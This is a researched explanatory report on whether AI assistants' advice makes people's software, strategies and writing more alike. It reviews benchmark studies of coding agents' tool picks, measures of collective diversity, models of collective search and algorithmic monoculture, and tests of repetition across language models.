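# Does AI advice steer many people toward the same conventional solutions?

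## What it means for AI advice to make solutions alike

Homogenization means that different people's results are more alike than they would have been without AI. Researchers study it because many people now bring similar problems to a few large language models, the text-generating systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. If the assistants give everyone much the same answer and people act on it, software, companies and research projects may become more alike without anyone intending it, even if each person received good advice.

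Suppose several hundred small software teams each ask an AI assistant which database to use. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) put questions of this kind to Claude Code, a coding agent, which is an AI system that reads a project, chooses and installs tools, and writes and runs code. One prompt was "i need a database, what should i use". Claude Code picked PostgreSQL in 58% of the 125 answers that made a clear choice of database, Supabase in 24% and SQLite in 16%. MongoDB, a well-known alternative, was never the first choice. Ong and Vikati's firm, Amplifying, which sells benchmarks to makers of software tools, repeated the test on a newer model later in 2026. PostgreSQL still led, with 53% of picks, according to Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*.

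PostgreSQL is a reasonable answer because it is free, mature and well documented, and an experienced engineer might have suggested it too. A team that asks which framework to build on, or how to organize itself, is in a similar position. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) gave seven models a series of either-or business decisions, such as whether to centralize or distribute authority. On most of them, the models tended to favor the same option.

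### Four links from similar advice to harm

Four things have to hold before any of this matters, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Models give similar advice. Researchers test this by putting the same question to one model many times, or to several models, and counting the answers. Such tests can cover thousands of prompts, but they say nothing about what a person would do with the answer.
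2. Users accept the advice. Here the evidence comes from experiments that track what people keep, change or throw away, and from records of finished work.
3. The group's choices converge more than they would have without AI. This needs a comparison, either with people whom an experimenter randomly assigned to work alone or with similar work from before the assistants spread.
4. The convergence does more harm than good. Theoretical models of groups searching for solutions bear on this, as do experiments in which AI agents do the searching, and records of failures that hit many users at once.

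There is plenty of evidence that AI advice is similar, though the findings vary. The literature review in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) cites several studies in which models favored particular programming languages, libraries and cloud providers, and passed over less popular libraries that would have done the same job. But different assistants often favor different options. In *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, Ong (2026) found that the two agents had the same top choice in 7 of 12 tool categories.

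It is easy to slide from similar advice to acceptance without noticing. Armature's *Which tools do Claude Code, Codex and Cursor choose?* (2026) opens with an amateur who wants a travel app to remember its data and a senior engineer who wants a managed database with predictable costs. They use different agents on different projects. Both agents propose Neon, a hosted form of PostgreSQL, and both users say yes. But these users were simulated. Armature had another AI model play the human, and that model always took the top recommendation or told the agent to pick the best option itself. Acceptance was part of the set-up, so the experiment cannot count as evidence of it. (Armature also has an interest here, since it sells services to companies that want coding agents to choose their products.)

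Real users probably accept some kinds of advice much more readily than others. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, argues that how alike solutions become depends on which choices people specify and which they delegate. A developer may name the algorithm and leave the data-loading code to the assistant. The algorithm then stays as varied as the developers are, while the data-loading code drifts toward the model's default recommendation, which is what it proposes when the user has not named a tool, method or strategy. Burtch adds that this division can shift, since someone who only cares that a bug goes away may delegate the strategy as well.

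Some arithmetic shows why the comparison with life before AI is not a formality. Let *p* be the share of advice that names PostgreSQL, *a* the share of teams that follow the advice, and *b* the share that would have chosen PostgreSQL anyway. If the other teams choose as they always did, PostgreSQL's new share is

*ap* + (1 − *a*)*b*.

If *p* is 58%, as in Ong and Vikati, and half the teams follow the advice, PostgreSQL's share rises to 39% when 20% of teams would have used it anyway, and to 54% when 50% would have. When 80% would have, its share falls to 69%, so the teams become more varied even though the advice favors PostgreSQL. These values of *a* and *b* are invented, and researchers would have to measure the real ones before a test of model recommendations could support a claim about homogenization.

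### Individual breadth and collective diversity

Individual breadth is how many different tools, languages or approaches one person uses. Collective diversity is how much a group's solutions differ from one another. One can increase while the other decreases.

If four developers each use one library, all different, the group uses four libraries. If all four then start consulting an assistant and end up using the same two, the group's total falls to two, even though each developer now uses one more than before.

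| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Libraries per developer | 1 | 2 |
| Libraries in the whole group | 4 | 2 |

Each developer now uses twice as many different tools as before, but the group as a whole uses half as many. A survey of individual developers would show an improvement, because each would truthfully report using a wider range of tools.

The example adapts one from *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) about recommender systems, the software that suggests products or songs. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) found the same pattern in all but one of its simulated recommenders, which broadened individual shoppers' purchases while narrowing the group's by as much as 28%.

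Holtz and colleagues' own experiment, however, found that personal suggestions made people's listening less alike than popular ones did. They analyzed a trial on about 850,000 Spotify subscribers, some of whom received podcast suggestions based on their music listening, while the rest received podcasts popular among people of their age, gender and country. Among those who streamed any podcasts, listeners with personal suggestions had a range of podcast categories 11.5% narrower than the others, but diversity across listeners was 6% higher. Personal suggestions had pushed listeners into different niches. The 11.5% figure is not strictly causal, because the suggestions also changed who listened at all. Because the comparison group received popular podcasts, the trial shows that personal suggestions vary more across people than a popularity chart does, but not that they vary more than what people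 would find unaided.

How much AI advice makes solutions alike depends largely on whether an assistant responds to real differences among its users or gives them all the popular answer in slightly different words.

### Surface form and approach

Those different words complicate measurement. Two solutions can be alike in surface form (how someone wrote or assembled them) or in approach (the strategy for solving the problem).

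Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked several leading models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Every answer used Euclid's argument, in which multiplying together any finite list of primes and adding one gives a number that must have a prime factor not on the list. The theorem has at least 200 known proofs, and some have little in common with Euclid's. Euler's, for example, uses the fact that the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Ten write-ups of Euclid's proof can differ in every sentence, but a student who reads them all still learns only one way to prove the theorem.

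Code can show the reverse, since programs can share variable names but use different methods. To check the measures in a study of programming contests, Burtch built artificial programs that combined five methods of statistical modeling with five conventions for naming variables. On one measure, which counts short fragments of code and gives more weight to rare ones, programs with the same variable names scored as similar even when their methods differed. On another, taken from a code search system, programs with the same method scored as similar whatever their variable names. A finding that code has become more alike is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of measure was used. In the contest entries themselves, Burtch found convergence only on the measure that counts code fragments.

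Surface form can matter, however. A program's libraries are part of its assembly, not its strategy, yet a flaw in a popular library reaches every program that includes it. Programs can also be alike without sharing a product. When Amplifying asked the newer model to add caching (a temporary store that saves a program from fetching the same data twice), the model wrote the cache itself in 16 of 28 answers. Counting only products would not reveal that all 16 caches follow one design, which keeps the data in the program's own memory and discards it after a set time.

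### Average distance, and what it can miss

A common way to put a number on collective diversity is to take the average distance between two randomly drawn solutions. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, write it as

CDiv(*O*) = E[1 − *k*(*o*, *o*′)],

where *o* and *o*′ are two items drawn at random from the set *O*, E stands for the average over all such draws, and *k* is a similarity score that equals 1 for identical items and approaches 0 for very different ones.

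Suppose solutions A and B are close, at a distance of 0.2, and solution C is 0.8 from each of them. The average distance over the three pairs is (0.2 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.6. If C's author then follows the same advice as the other two authors and C ends up 0.2 from both A and B, the average drops to 0.2.

Read literally, Nguyen and colleagues' formula also allows the same item to be drawn twice, which gives a distance of zero. With the original three solutions, this happens in three of the nine equally likely draws, so the average is 0.4 instead of 0.6. The difference hardly matters for large sets, and is 2% for the 50 items that Nguyen and colleagues collected per task and setting.

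Some solutions, such as the choice of a database, can only be the same or different. The distance between two of them is then 0 or 1, and the average distance is the chance that two random picks differ. In Ong and Vikati's data, two randomly drawn answers name the same database product about 42% of the time. But Supabase is built on PostgreSQL, and if the two are counted as one, the figure rises to 70%. Both figures are valid. A team worried about its supplier going out of business would want the 42% figure, and a team worried about a bug in PostgreSQL would want the 70% figure.

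An average distance also doesn't show how many different ideas a group contains. If four solutions form two pairs of duplicates, with a distance of 1 between the pairs, the average distance is 2/3. Four solutions that are all 2/3 apart have the same average, though the first group contains two ideas and the second contains four. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by splitting models' answers into separate factual claims, grouping the claims that mean the same thing, and calculating how many equally common claims would give the same spread. On that scale, a score twice as high means twice as much variety, and the database picks score about 2.8, equivalent to 2.8 equally popular options.

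For essays, designs and programs nobody can list the options in advance, so researchers usually fall back on embedding distance. A model turns each text or program into a long list of numbers that represents its content, and the distance between two lists stands in for the difference between the two works. This scales to any number of items, but it can go wrong in several ways:

- Whoever trained the embedding model settled which differences would count, as Burtch's artificial programs show.
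- A small change can reverse the meaning of a text. Two memos that share almost every sentence may sit close together although one recommends a merger and the other advises against it.
- Two programs with little else in common may rely on the same faulty component. They will look far apart and fail on the same day.
- Distance takes no account of quality. Nonsense is very different from good answers, so a model that produces more of it can look more diverse. Kirsten and colleagues deal with this by measuring how much of the range of *valid* answers a model covers.

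### Conventions before AI

Similarity among solutions would be hard to interpret even with perfect measures, because people's solutions were already alike before AI advice. Textbooks teach the standard proof, and Euclid's was the usual one long before any model repeated it. Search engines put the same few pages at the top for everyone, and readers of programming forums copy the answer with the most votes. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025) notes that developers usually start a web application from a mainstream framework such as Spring Boot, Django or Express.js. Some conventions have no technical merit. Programmers who need an arbitrary starting number for a random process often type 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. Burtch estimates that about 42% of the contest programs that set such a number already used it when ChatGPT appeared.

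DiMaggio and Powell, in *The iron cage revisited* (2000, first published in 1983), argued that once a set of organizations forms a recognizable field, rational managers make them more alike while trying to change them. They named three pressures: coercive, from governments and funders; mimetic, when uncertain managers copy others; and normative, from shared professional training. One of their cases was WNET, a New York public television station facing deep budget cuts. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*, recounts how consultants advised the station, which had many small autonomous departments, to adopt a more top-down structure, after which it looked like any other broadcaster. Abrahamson (1996), in *Management Fashion*, traced management fashions to consulting firms, management gurus, the business press and business schools.

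Romasanta and colleagues criticize a language model's strategic advice by comparing it to that of a new MBA graduate or junior consultant. The comparison also suggests that a company which replaces its consultants with a chatbot may get much the same fashionable ideas at a lower price. Rogelberg (2026) raises this possibility in *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*.

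AI could still add to the older pressures. Consultants, textbooks and forums differ among themselves, and a developer in one community may never hear the conventions of another, but a single popular model can serve all of these communities. It has also learned from the text those older sources produced, so it may pass their conventions on to people who would otherwise have missed them. Ong and Vikati concede that they cannot tell whether a tool is chosen because it is better or because it appears more often in the training data. The difference may not matter much to a team that wants a working database, but it matters a good deal to the makers of newer tools that little has been written about.

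The choice of comparison can even reverse a result. Wright and colleagues tested 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025 and found that newer models' answers contained a substantially wider variety of claims than older models' answers. Yet all 27 offered less variety than the top 40 pages of a Google search on the same topics. Few people read 40 pages, so this baseline probably includes much more than most searchers took in. Nguyen and colleagues instead used people who worked without an AI agent as the baseline, and found that diversity generally fell as more people used one. That comparison is closer to the definition of homogenization, but the tasks were short stories and imaginative hypotheses, which have no standard textbook answer.

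## What models of collective search predict

Even if a careful comparison showed that AI advice had made a group's solutions more alike, we wouldn't know whether the group had lost anything, because nobody has tried the missing alternatives to see what they were worth. Theorists get around this by building simple models in which they set the value of every option, then comparing groups that copy a lot with groups that copy little.

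The central choice in most of these models is between exploration (trying options of uncertain value) and exploitation (using the best option known so far).

### What one team's test is worth to a hundred

Suppose a known method yields 0.6 per round. A new method has a 0.2 probability of yielding 0.8 per round and otherwise yields 0.4, so its expected yield is 0.48. A team has 20 rounds and needs ten of them to find out which yield the new method has.

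Testing lowers the team's expected payoff by 10 × (0.6 − 0.48) = 1.2. If the new method turns out to be good, the team gains an extra 0.2 in each of the ten remaining rounds, or 2 in total. That happens one time in five, so the expected gain is 0.4. On balance, testing reduces the expected payoff by 0.8, so an adviser who cares about this team should recommend the known method.

If 100 teams can use the result, the expected gain is 100 × 0.4 = 40, and the cost is still 1.2 because only one team has to run the test. An adviser who gives each team the advice that is best for that team alone therefore leaves the group 38.8 worse off than if one team had run the test.

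The conflict depends on the numbers. A team would run the test for its own benefit if the test took fewer than five rounds, or if the team expected to be around for more than 40. With the original numbers, one test benefits the group overall once four teams can use the result. But if all 100 teams ran it, they would give up 120 to gain the same 40. The group does best when one team experiments and publishes what it finds, while the other 99 stick to convention in the meantime. Collective search can therefore work well even when nearly all teams do the same thing, as long as at least one does something different.

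The team running the test loses 0.8 while the others gain 39.6 between them, so each team would prefer that another team ran it. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) reports a related conflict among people writing metaphors, in which AI-supplied ideas raised individual writers' ratings but made the whole pool less varied.

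### Learning too quickly from a shared code

The worked example assumes the new method already exists. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) asked where new ideas come from in an organization whose members learn from a common source, and how the supply of new ideas can run out.

His simulated organization faces a reality made up of 30 facts, each of which is either 1 or −1. Each of its 50 members starts with random beliefs about these facts, including some blanks. The organization also has a code, a set of official beliefs that starts out entirely blank. In every period two things happen:

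- Wherever a member disagrees with the code, the member switches to the code's belief with a fixed probability, which March calls the socialization rate.
- The code shifts toward the majority view among those members who are right about more facts than the code is.

Nobody in this model observes reality directly, so knowledge improves only when some members happen to be right where the code is wrong, and the code changes to match their views before they abandon them. Eventually everyone's views match the code, including its mistakes, and learning stops.

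March found that organizations ended up knowing more when members adopted the code slowly, especially if the code adapted quickly. A mixture of fast and slow learners also did better than a uniform group with the same average speed. The slow learners contributed most of the improvement but the fast learners got most of the benefit, which is the same problem as in the worked example. March points out that nobody has an obvious reason to learn slowly while others learn fast.

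New recruits can have the same effect as slow learners. They know less on average than the people they replace, but what they know overlaps less with the code. When socialization was fast, moderate turnover improved the code. Turnover mattered even more when March let reality change, giving each fact a 2% chance of flipping each period. Without newcomers, the code's knowledge rose for a while and then fell to the level of chance, because once all the members agreed with the code, they could no longer correct it. Replacing a tenth of the members each period prevented this decline.

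Comparing an AI assistant to the code in March's model suggests that the outcome depends on how fast users give up their own views and whether people with different experience keep arriving. However, March's code can identify members whose beliefs are more accurate than its own, which an assistant may be unable to do.

### Networks that spread solutions quickly

The members in March's model communicate only through the code. Lazer and Friedman (2007), in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, instead let simulated problem-solvers see one another's work. Each solver copies a neighbor's solution if it is better than their own, and otherwise tries a small change and keeps it if it helps. The problems are complex, meaning that the value of one choice depends on several others. A solver can therefore get stuck on a solution that every small change makes worse, even though a much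 better one exists.

On these problems, networks that spread solutions quickly did better in the short run but worse in the long run. Everyone soon adopted and refined the best early solution, abandoning other starting points that would have led to better ones. Moderately connected networks did best over intermediate periods.

*Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment with networks of 16 people. Members of densely clustered networks gathered more varied information but proposed less varied theories about what it meant. If the same holds for AI advice, an assistant might lead people to consider more varied facts but reach more similar conclusions.

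The philosopher Kevin Zollman applied similar reasoning to science. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains his model with doctors who choose between two drugs. The doctors all know that drug A works in half of cases. Drug B works in 50.1% of cases, but the doctors know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence that B is better, prescribes whichever drug seems better, and then uses Bayes's rule to revise that confidence based on their own results and those of the doctors they are in contact with.

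Only doctors who prescribe drug B produce evidence about it. If an unlucky run of results persuades all of them to stop, the group gets no more evidence and never learns that B is better. Zollman simulated groups of three to ten doctors and found that fully connected groups agreed sooner but chose the worse drug more often than groups arranged in a ring, where each doctor hears from only two neighbors. In a ring, misleading results reach few people, so somebody is likely to keep testing B long enough to show that it is better. Zollman later found that strong initial opinions have a similar effect, because doctors who hold them also keep testing for longer.

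Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model under a much wider range of conditions. They raised the better option's success rate to as much as 70%, varied the number of trials per round from 1 to 6,000, and used groups of 4 to 100. Poor communication helped only where learning was especially hard, with few researchers, few trials per round and a small difference between the options. Elsewhere, sparse networks learned more slowly.

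The difference between the drugs in Zollman's original case is very hard to detect. A doctor would need results from about a million patients to distinguish cure rates of 50% and 50.1% at two standard errors, compared with about 100 patients for rates of 50% and 60%. The difference also has little effect on patients, since a community that settles on the wrong drug loses one cure per thousand. If two databases differ this little, it hardly matters which one everybody uses.

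The reply does not refute Lazer and Friedman's result, however. Their solvers have trouble because choices interact, and more data about two fixed options would not help with that. But the reply does mean we can't assume fast communication is harmful without knowing what kind of problem a group faces.

The model in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) is closer to AI advice. Users arrive one at a time and pick whichever of two options has the better record so far. They either all share one record or belong to separate groups that each keep their own. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, the shared record is more likely to leave society unable to tell which option is better. With a shared record, an early run of bad luck can stop everyone from trying a good option, whereas separate groups give it several chances.

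Their measure favors the separate groups because it counts a success when the evidence from all groups combined points to the better option, even if the groups never combine their evidence and some keep using the worse option. Hedden and Raghavan also give several reasons why the problem may be mild in practice. Large platforms deliberately show some results they expect to be worse, to learn about them. Users have different tastes, and some ignore recommendations. Even a small fraction of users who like taking risks can explore enough for everybody, much as one team in a hundred was enough in the worked example.

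### When a more accurate adviser lowers the total

In the models above, the group does worse because it stops learning. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that a shared algorithm that is more accurate than what it replaces can still do harm in a single round, without any surprise or breakdown.

In one model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm. The human evaluators make independent errors, while the algorithm is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firm that moves second hires the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list.

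In a small example of the effect, three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0. The Mallows model, one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor for each pair of candidates in the wrong order. If that factor is 0.5 for the human evaluators and 0.46 for the algorithm, the algorithm puts the best candidate first 60% of the time and a human does so 57% of the time. The average value of a firm's hire is then as follows.

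| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own evaluator | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever the other firm does. Both therefore adopt it and get 6.18 each, although each would have got 6.21 if both had kept their own human evaluators. When the algorithm underrates the best candidate, it does so for both firms, whereas a second human may catch the first one's mistake. The best candidate goes unhired 12.7% of the time when both firms use the algorithm and 11.6% of the time when both use people.

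Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that two firms hiring in turn will both adopt even though it leaves them jointly worse off, provided two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must still be worth more on average than the runner-up on that list. Second, the firm hiring second must do better when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking.

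The loss in these examples is modest. Kleinberg and Raghavan report a loss of about 4% with two firms, and in a case with three firms, each gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. A sufficiently accurate algorithm removes the loss, and in the example above, lowering the algorithm's factor from 0.46 to 0.44 is enough. The conditions also do not always hold. Under another standard model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and in one case with 15 candidates, a firm does better by using its competitor's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

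In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove a limit on the loss for any number of firms and sources of advice. When no firm can gain by changing its source of advice, the total value of the hires is at least half of what the best possible arrangement would give. (This Kleinberg is Robert; the one who wrote the 2021 paper is Jon.)

The proof compares the two outcomes by considering two cases. In the first, at least half the value of the best arrangement comes from candidates whom other firms would hire anyway, so the group already has that half. In the second, more than half comes from candidates who would still be free when a firm's turn came. Each firm could then expect to get at least its share of that value by switching to the advice it would use in the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms must already be getting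 at least that much in total.

A guarantee of one half still allows serious losses, though Hedden and Raghavan note that the loss is usually much smaller. The guarantee also assumes that candidates have no negative value and that advice is more likely to rank any two of them correctly than incorrectly. If a source systematically ranks a better option below a worse one, the guarantee weakens, and with enough bias it disappears. This is a concern for AI advice because researchers have measured a preference for popular libraries in language models.

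Hiring also differs from choosing software because only one firm can hire a given candidate, while a hundred teams can all install PostgreSQL. Kleinberg and Raghavan's loss arises because the second firm has to hire someone else, so it does not carry over directly to tools. But scarcity also protects firms that hire. As Hedden and Raghavan observe, firms that cannot all have the top candidate must try others, and so learn about them. Scarcity does not force software teams to try other tools. Business strategy and some research are more like hiring. For example, only one company can patent a given drug compound, so companies with the same predictions still have a reason to pursue different compounds.

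### One hundred firms and a shared catalogue

*Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (Almirall and Tucci, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a simulation of 100 firms over 400 rounds. Each firm consists of 48 yes-or-no decisions. The value of each decision depends on some of the others, so a practice that helps one firm may hurt another. In each round, a firm tries to improve by changing one decision. If it can't find an improvement that way, it may learn from other firms.

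Almirall and Tucci compare different ways for firms to learn. In one, a firm looks at ten fixed neighbors and copies part of the most successful one. In another, it consults a shared catalogue of practices. Each practice is a partial template shared by at least two of ten leading configurations. The firm works out how several of these practices would perform in its own situation and adopts the best.

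Diversity here is the share of firms with a distinct configuration. During the last 200 rounds, copying the best peer cut diversity from 0.980 to 0.839, while choosing from the catalogue by local fit cut it from 0.975 to 0.915. Halfway through the simulation, Almirall and Tucci could detect no difference in how good the firms' solutions were under the two arrangements. By the end, the firms with the catalogue had found better ones.

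A shared source of advice therefore does not necessarily reduce variety quickly. The comparison does not show why, because the two arrangements differ both in where practices come from and in how firms choose among them. The measure is also coarse, because two firms count as distinct if they differ in even one of 48 decisions. An industry's firms could become much more alike before the count changed.

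Firms gain little from judging practices for themselves when the firms that produced those practices are nearly identical. Almirall and Tucci compared firms that could evaluate ten catalogue entries with firms that saw only one. In the most diverse industries, comparing entries raised the best solution found by 0.0091, on a scale where the best solutions score a little over 0.7. In the most uniform industries, it added only 0.0004, because the practices all fit about equally well.

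They also forced every firm that turned to the catalogue to adopt its most widely supported practice. The best solution got worse by 0.0099, but the firms became less alike. The average number of decisions on which two firms differed rose from 18.1 to 22.6, because the imposed practice fitted badly and each firm fixed the resulting problems in its own way. Solutions can therefore get worse without becoming more alike, and someone who measured only how much these firms differed would have judged the mandate a success.

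Halfway through some runs, Almirall and Tucci disrupted the environment by redrawing the value of every decision. The best solution found in the most uniform industry was slightly better with the disruption (0.7160) than without it (0.7108), while in the most diverse industry it was worse (0.7317, compared with 0.7402). The uniform firms had run out of improvements, and the disruption gave them new ones to find. The diverse firms had built up a useful catalogue, which lost much of its value. Even so, the diverse industry did better with the disruption than the uniform industry did with or without it.

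Almirall and Tucci use generative AI to motivate their question, but no firm in their simulation consults a language model, and they describe the connection as an analogy. In that analogy, relying on one common language model resembles copying a single exemplar, and a collection of practices with many contributors resembles the catalogue. Where a real assistant falls between the two presumably depends on how well it or its user adapts the advice to the project.

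### When convergence is the better choice

The same body of theory also contains strong reasons to want people to converge. The simplest is that some choices are worth more when others make them too. Let one tool be worth 0.6 to a team working alone and another 0.7, and let every other team on the same tool add 0.01, because teams can then share code, answer each other's questions and hire people who already know it. The value to each of 100 teams is as follows:

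- If all use the better tool, each gets 0.7 + 0.99 = 1.69.
- If all use the worse tool, each gets 0.6 + 0.99 = 1.59.
- If half use each, the average is 0.65 + 0.49 = 1.14.

Agreement on the worse tool is much better than an even split. Agreement may matter much more for a file format or a way of exchanging data between programs than for an internal design choice, which other teams never see. The drawback is that a team that abandons the worse tool by itself falls from 1.59 to 0.7, so no team moves. March also discusses this kind of trap, in which skill in an inferior activity can grow until it crowds out better ones. In principle, a shared adviser could help by changing its default recommendation for all 100 teams at once, which could bring about a move that no team would make alone.

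Convergence also does little harm on simple problems. If small improvements always lead to the best solution, it doesn't matter where anyone starts, and copying just gets everyone there sooner. Rosenstock and colleagues' easy cases are similar. Many requests to a coding assistant, such as reading a date from a file, are probably like this too, and a variety of solutions to them would not be useful.

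Conventional solutions also make more sense when time is short. In Lazer and Friedman's simulations, fast copying produced better results in the short run, and Almirall and Tucci's catalogue took more than 200 rounds to pull ahead. A team with a prototype due on Friday should use what works, but a group made up entirely of such teams may never find other solutions that work.

Standard advice is also more useful when errors do serious harm. March considers organizations that compete for rank and whose performance varies around an average. Variability helps when many compete to be first, because only an exceptional result wins, but it hurts when the aim is to avoid coming last. Suppose that following standard advice raises average performance from 0 to 0.3 and reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.7. With a normal distribution, the chance of a disaster (below −2) drops from 2.3% to about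 0.05%, but the chance of a triumph (above 2) also drops, from 2.3% to 0.8%, even though the average has gone up. A hospital storing patient records should accept that trade-off, while a research laboratory or a startup in a crowded market might not. The calculation treats each organization separately, so it leaves out the possibility that a fault in the standard advice harms all of them at once.

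Finally, a common adviser can pool knowledge. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms hiring from 1,000 candidates. Firms did worst when they shared one ordinary ranking, better with separate rankings, and slightly better still with a shared ranking that averaged the separate ones. In a second simulation, firms learned from their hires over 200 rounds. Pooling everyone's initial information led to clearly better hires than keeping it separate, and revealed the best candidates about as well. The ordinary shared ranking did worst because it contained less information, and sharing itself did no harm.

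The pooled ranking preserves what each evaluator noticed about each candidate. A language model has learned from the writing of very many people, so it seems closer to the pooled ranking than to one consultant's opinion, but its default recommendation may keep only the most common conclusion. That would lose much of the benefit of pooling. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that pooling is always practical, since someone has to collect the independent judgments.

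### Advice that becomes training data

These models of collective search treat the adviser as a fixed source or as one that learns from results. But AI developers train new models partly on public text and code, some of which people now write with the help of earlier models. This could create a feedback loop. In such a loop, an assistant recommends a popular library, and users adopt it and publish programs, tutorials and questions about it. The next model trains on that material and recommends the library even more often. A new library has few users, so there is little text about it for any model to learn from.

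AI advice does not always produce this loop. As in the earlier PostgreSQL example, a product's new share depends both on the teams that follow advice and on those that choose for themselves. Suppose half the teams follow advice, 55% of the others choose a given product, and that product starts with 55% of the training data. If the model recommends products in proportion to their share of that data, it recommends this one 55% of the time, and the product's share stays at 55% from one generation of models to the next.

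Suppose instead that the model exaggerates the leading product's share, following the rule *p* = *s*² / (*s*² + (1 − *s*)²), where *s* is the product's share of the training data and *p* is its share of the recommendations. A product with 55% of the data then gets 60% of the recommendations. If each model trains on the choices made under the previous one, the product's share rises to 57% after one generation and 60% after two, then levels off at about 69% because some teams still decide for themselves. If those teams also start choosing whatever is common around them, the share keeps climbing toward 100%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that the loop needs a model that recommends the leading option at a rate above its actual share, and that independent users can limit the effect.

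In March's model, the organizational code improves because it is updated only from members whose beliefs are more accurate than those in the code. AI developers can partly substitute for this selection by testing programs and training only on those that pass. This would keep broken programs out of the training data, but it could not restore approaches that people have stopped using. Almirall and Tucci make the same point about their catalogue, arguing that no method of selecting practices can recover experience the industry has lost.

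There is little direct evidence for the loop. The closest real case Hedden and Raghavan discuss is a hiring platform. If the first few recruiters scroll past a candidate, the platform may lower that candidate's ranking, and then nobody looks at the profile and the mistake is never corrected. This loop works because the platform keeps updating its ranking. In language models, it would have to work through retraining, which none of these theorists studied, so its strength there is conjecture.

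The loop could also keep outdated advice in circulation. Right after Almirall and Tucci redrew the value of every decision, 93.4% of the practices in the catalogue were still common enough among leading firms to stay in it, even though they no longer helped firms choose well. The catalogue recovered most of its value within about 20 rounds because the simulation kept rebuilding it from leading firms' current practices. When Almirall and Tucci kept old practices in the catalogue on purpose, the average firm did worse after the disruption. A language model trained on years of text may be closer to the catalogue that kept old practices, unless it looks up current documentation or tests its suggestions first.

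## Tests of what AI models recommend

Researchers have to measure how often a real AI adviser repeats itself, whereas a theorist simulating one can choose the rate. The measurement doesn't require human users.

### Repetition within a model and across models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as one for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. Each model answered each request 50 times, at a setting that makes answers fairly random. The study scored the similarity of answers as 1 minus the distance between their embeddings. For 79% of model-request pairs, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. For example, DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American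 one, both used the phrase "sleek, without compromising" to advertise an iPhone case.

Whether a score of 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but two descriptions of an iPhone case share a subject, vocabulary and rough length even if their ideas differ. Jiang and colleagues describe the unrelated pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

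Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for a fairer comparison in the same data. They chose pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as one metaphor describing time as a river and another describing it as a thief. The median similarity score for these pairs was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how they decided that two ideas differed, and 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported 61% above 0.8 for all answers to the same request, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but high scores are still two to three times as common as that alone would explain.

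In their best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and saw two groups of answers, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. In 2,150 answers from 43 of the models in the original study, 90% used a river, 3% used weaving, and the rest used dozens of other images. The answers were thus more concentrated than two equal groups would have been. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

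People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human writers might often use that metaphor too. Schaeffer and colleagues began collecting human answers online, but dropped the comparison because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three standard creativity tests to seven models from different companies and, as a human baseline, to 102 people. The table shows the average embedding distance between two respondents' answers.

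| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Think of unusual uses for an object, such as a fork | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Write a chain of associated words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| List ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models' answers were about as original as the people's, but the models resembled one another far more than the people did. Wenger and Kenett also compared their participants' answers with ones that other researchers had collected in person before chatbots spread, and found roughly similar variety. Format may explain some of the gap on the first test. When they kept only one-word answers, the gap shrank by about half, with distances of 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people.

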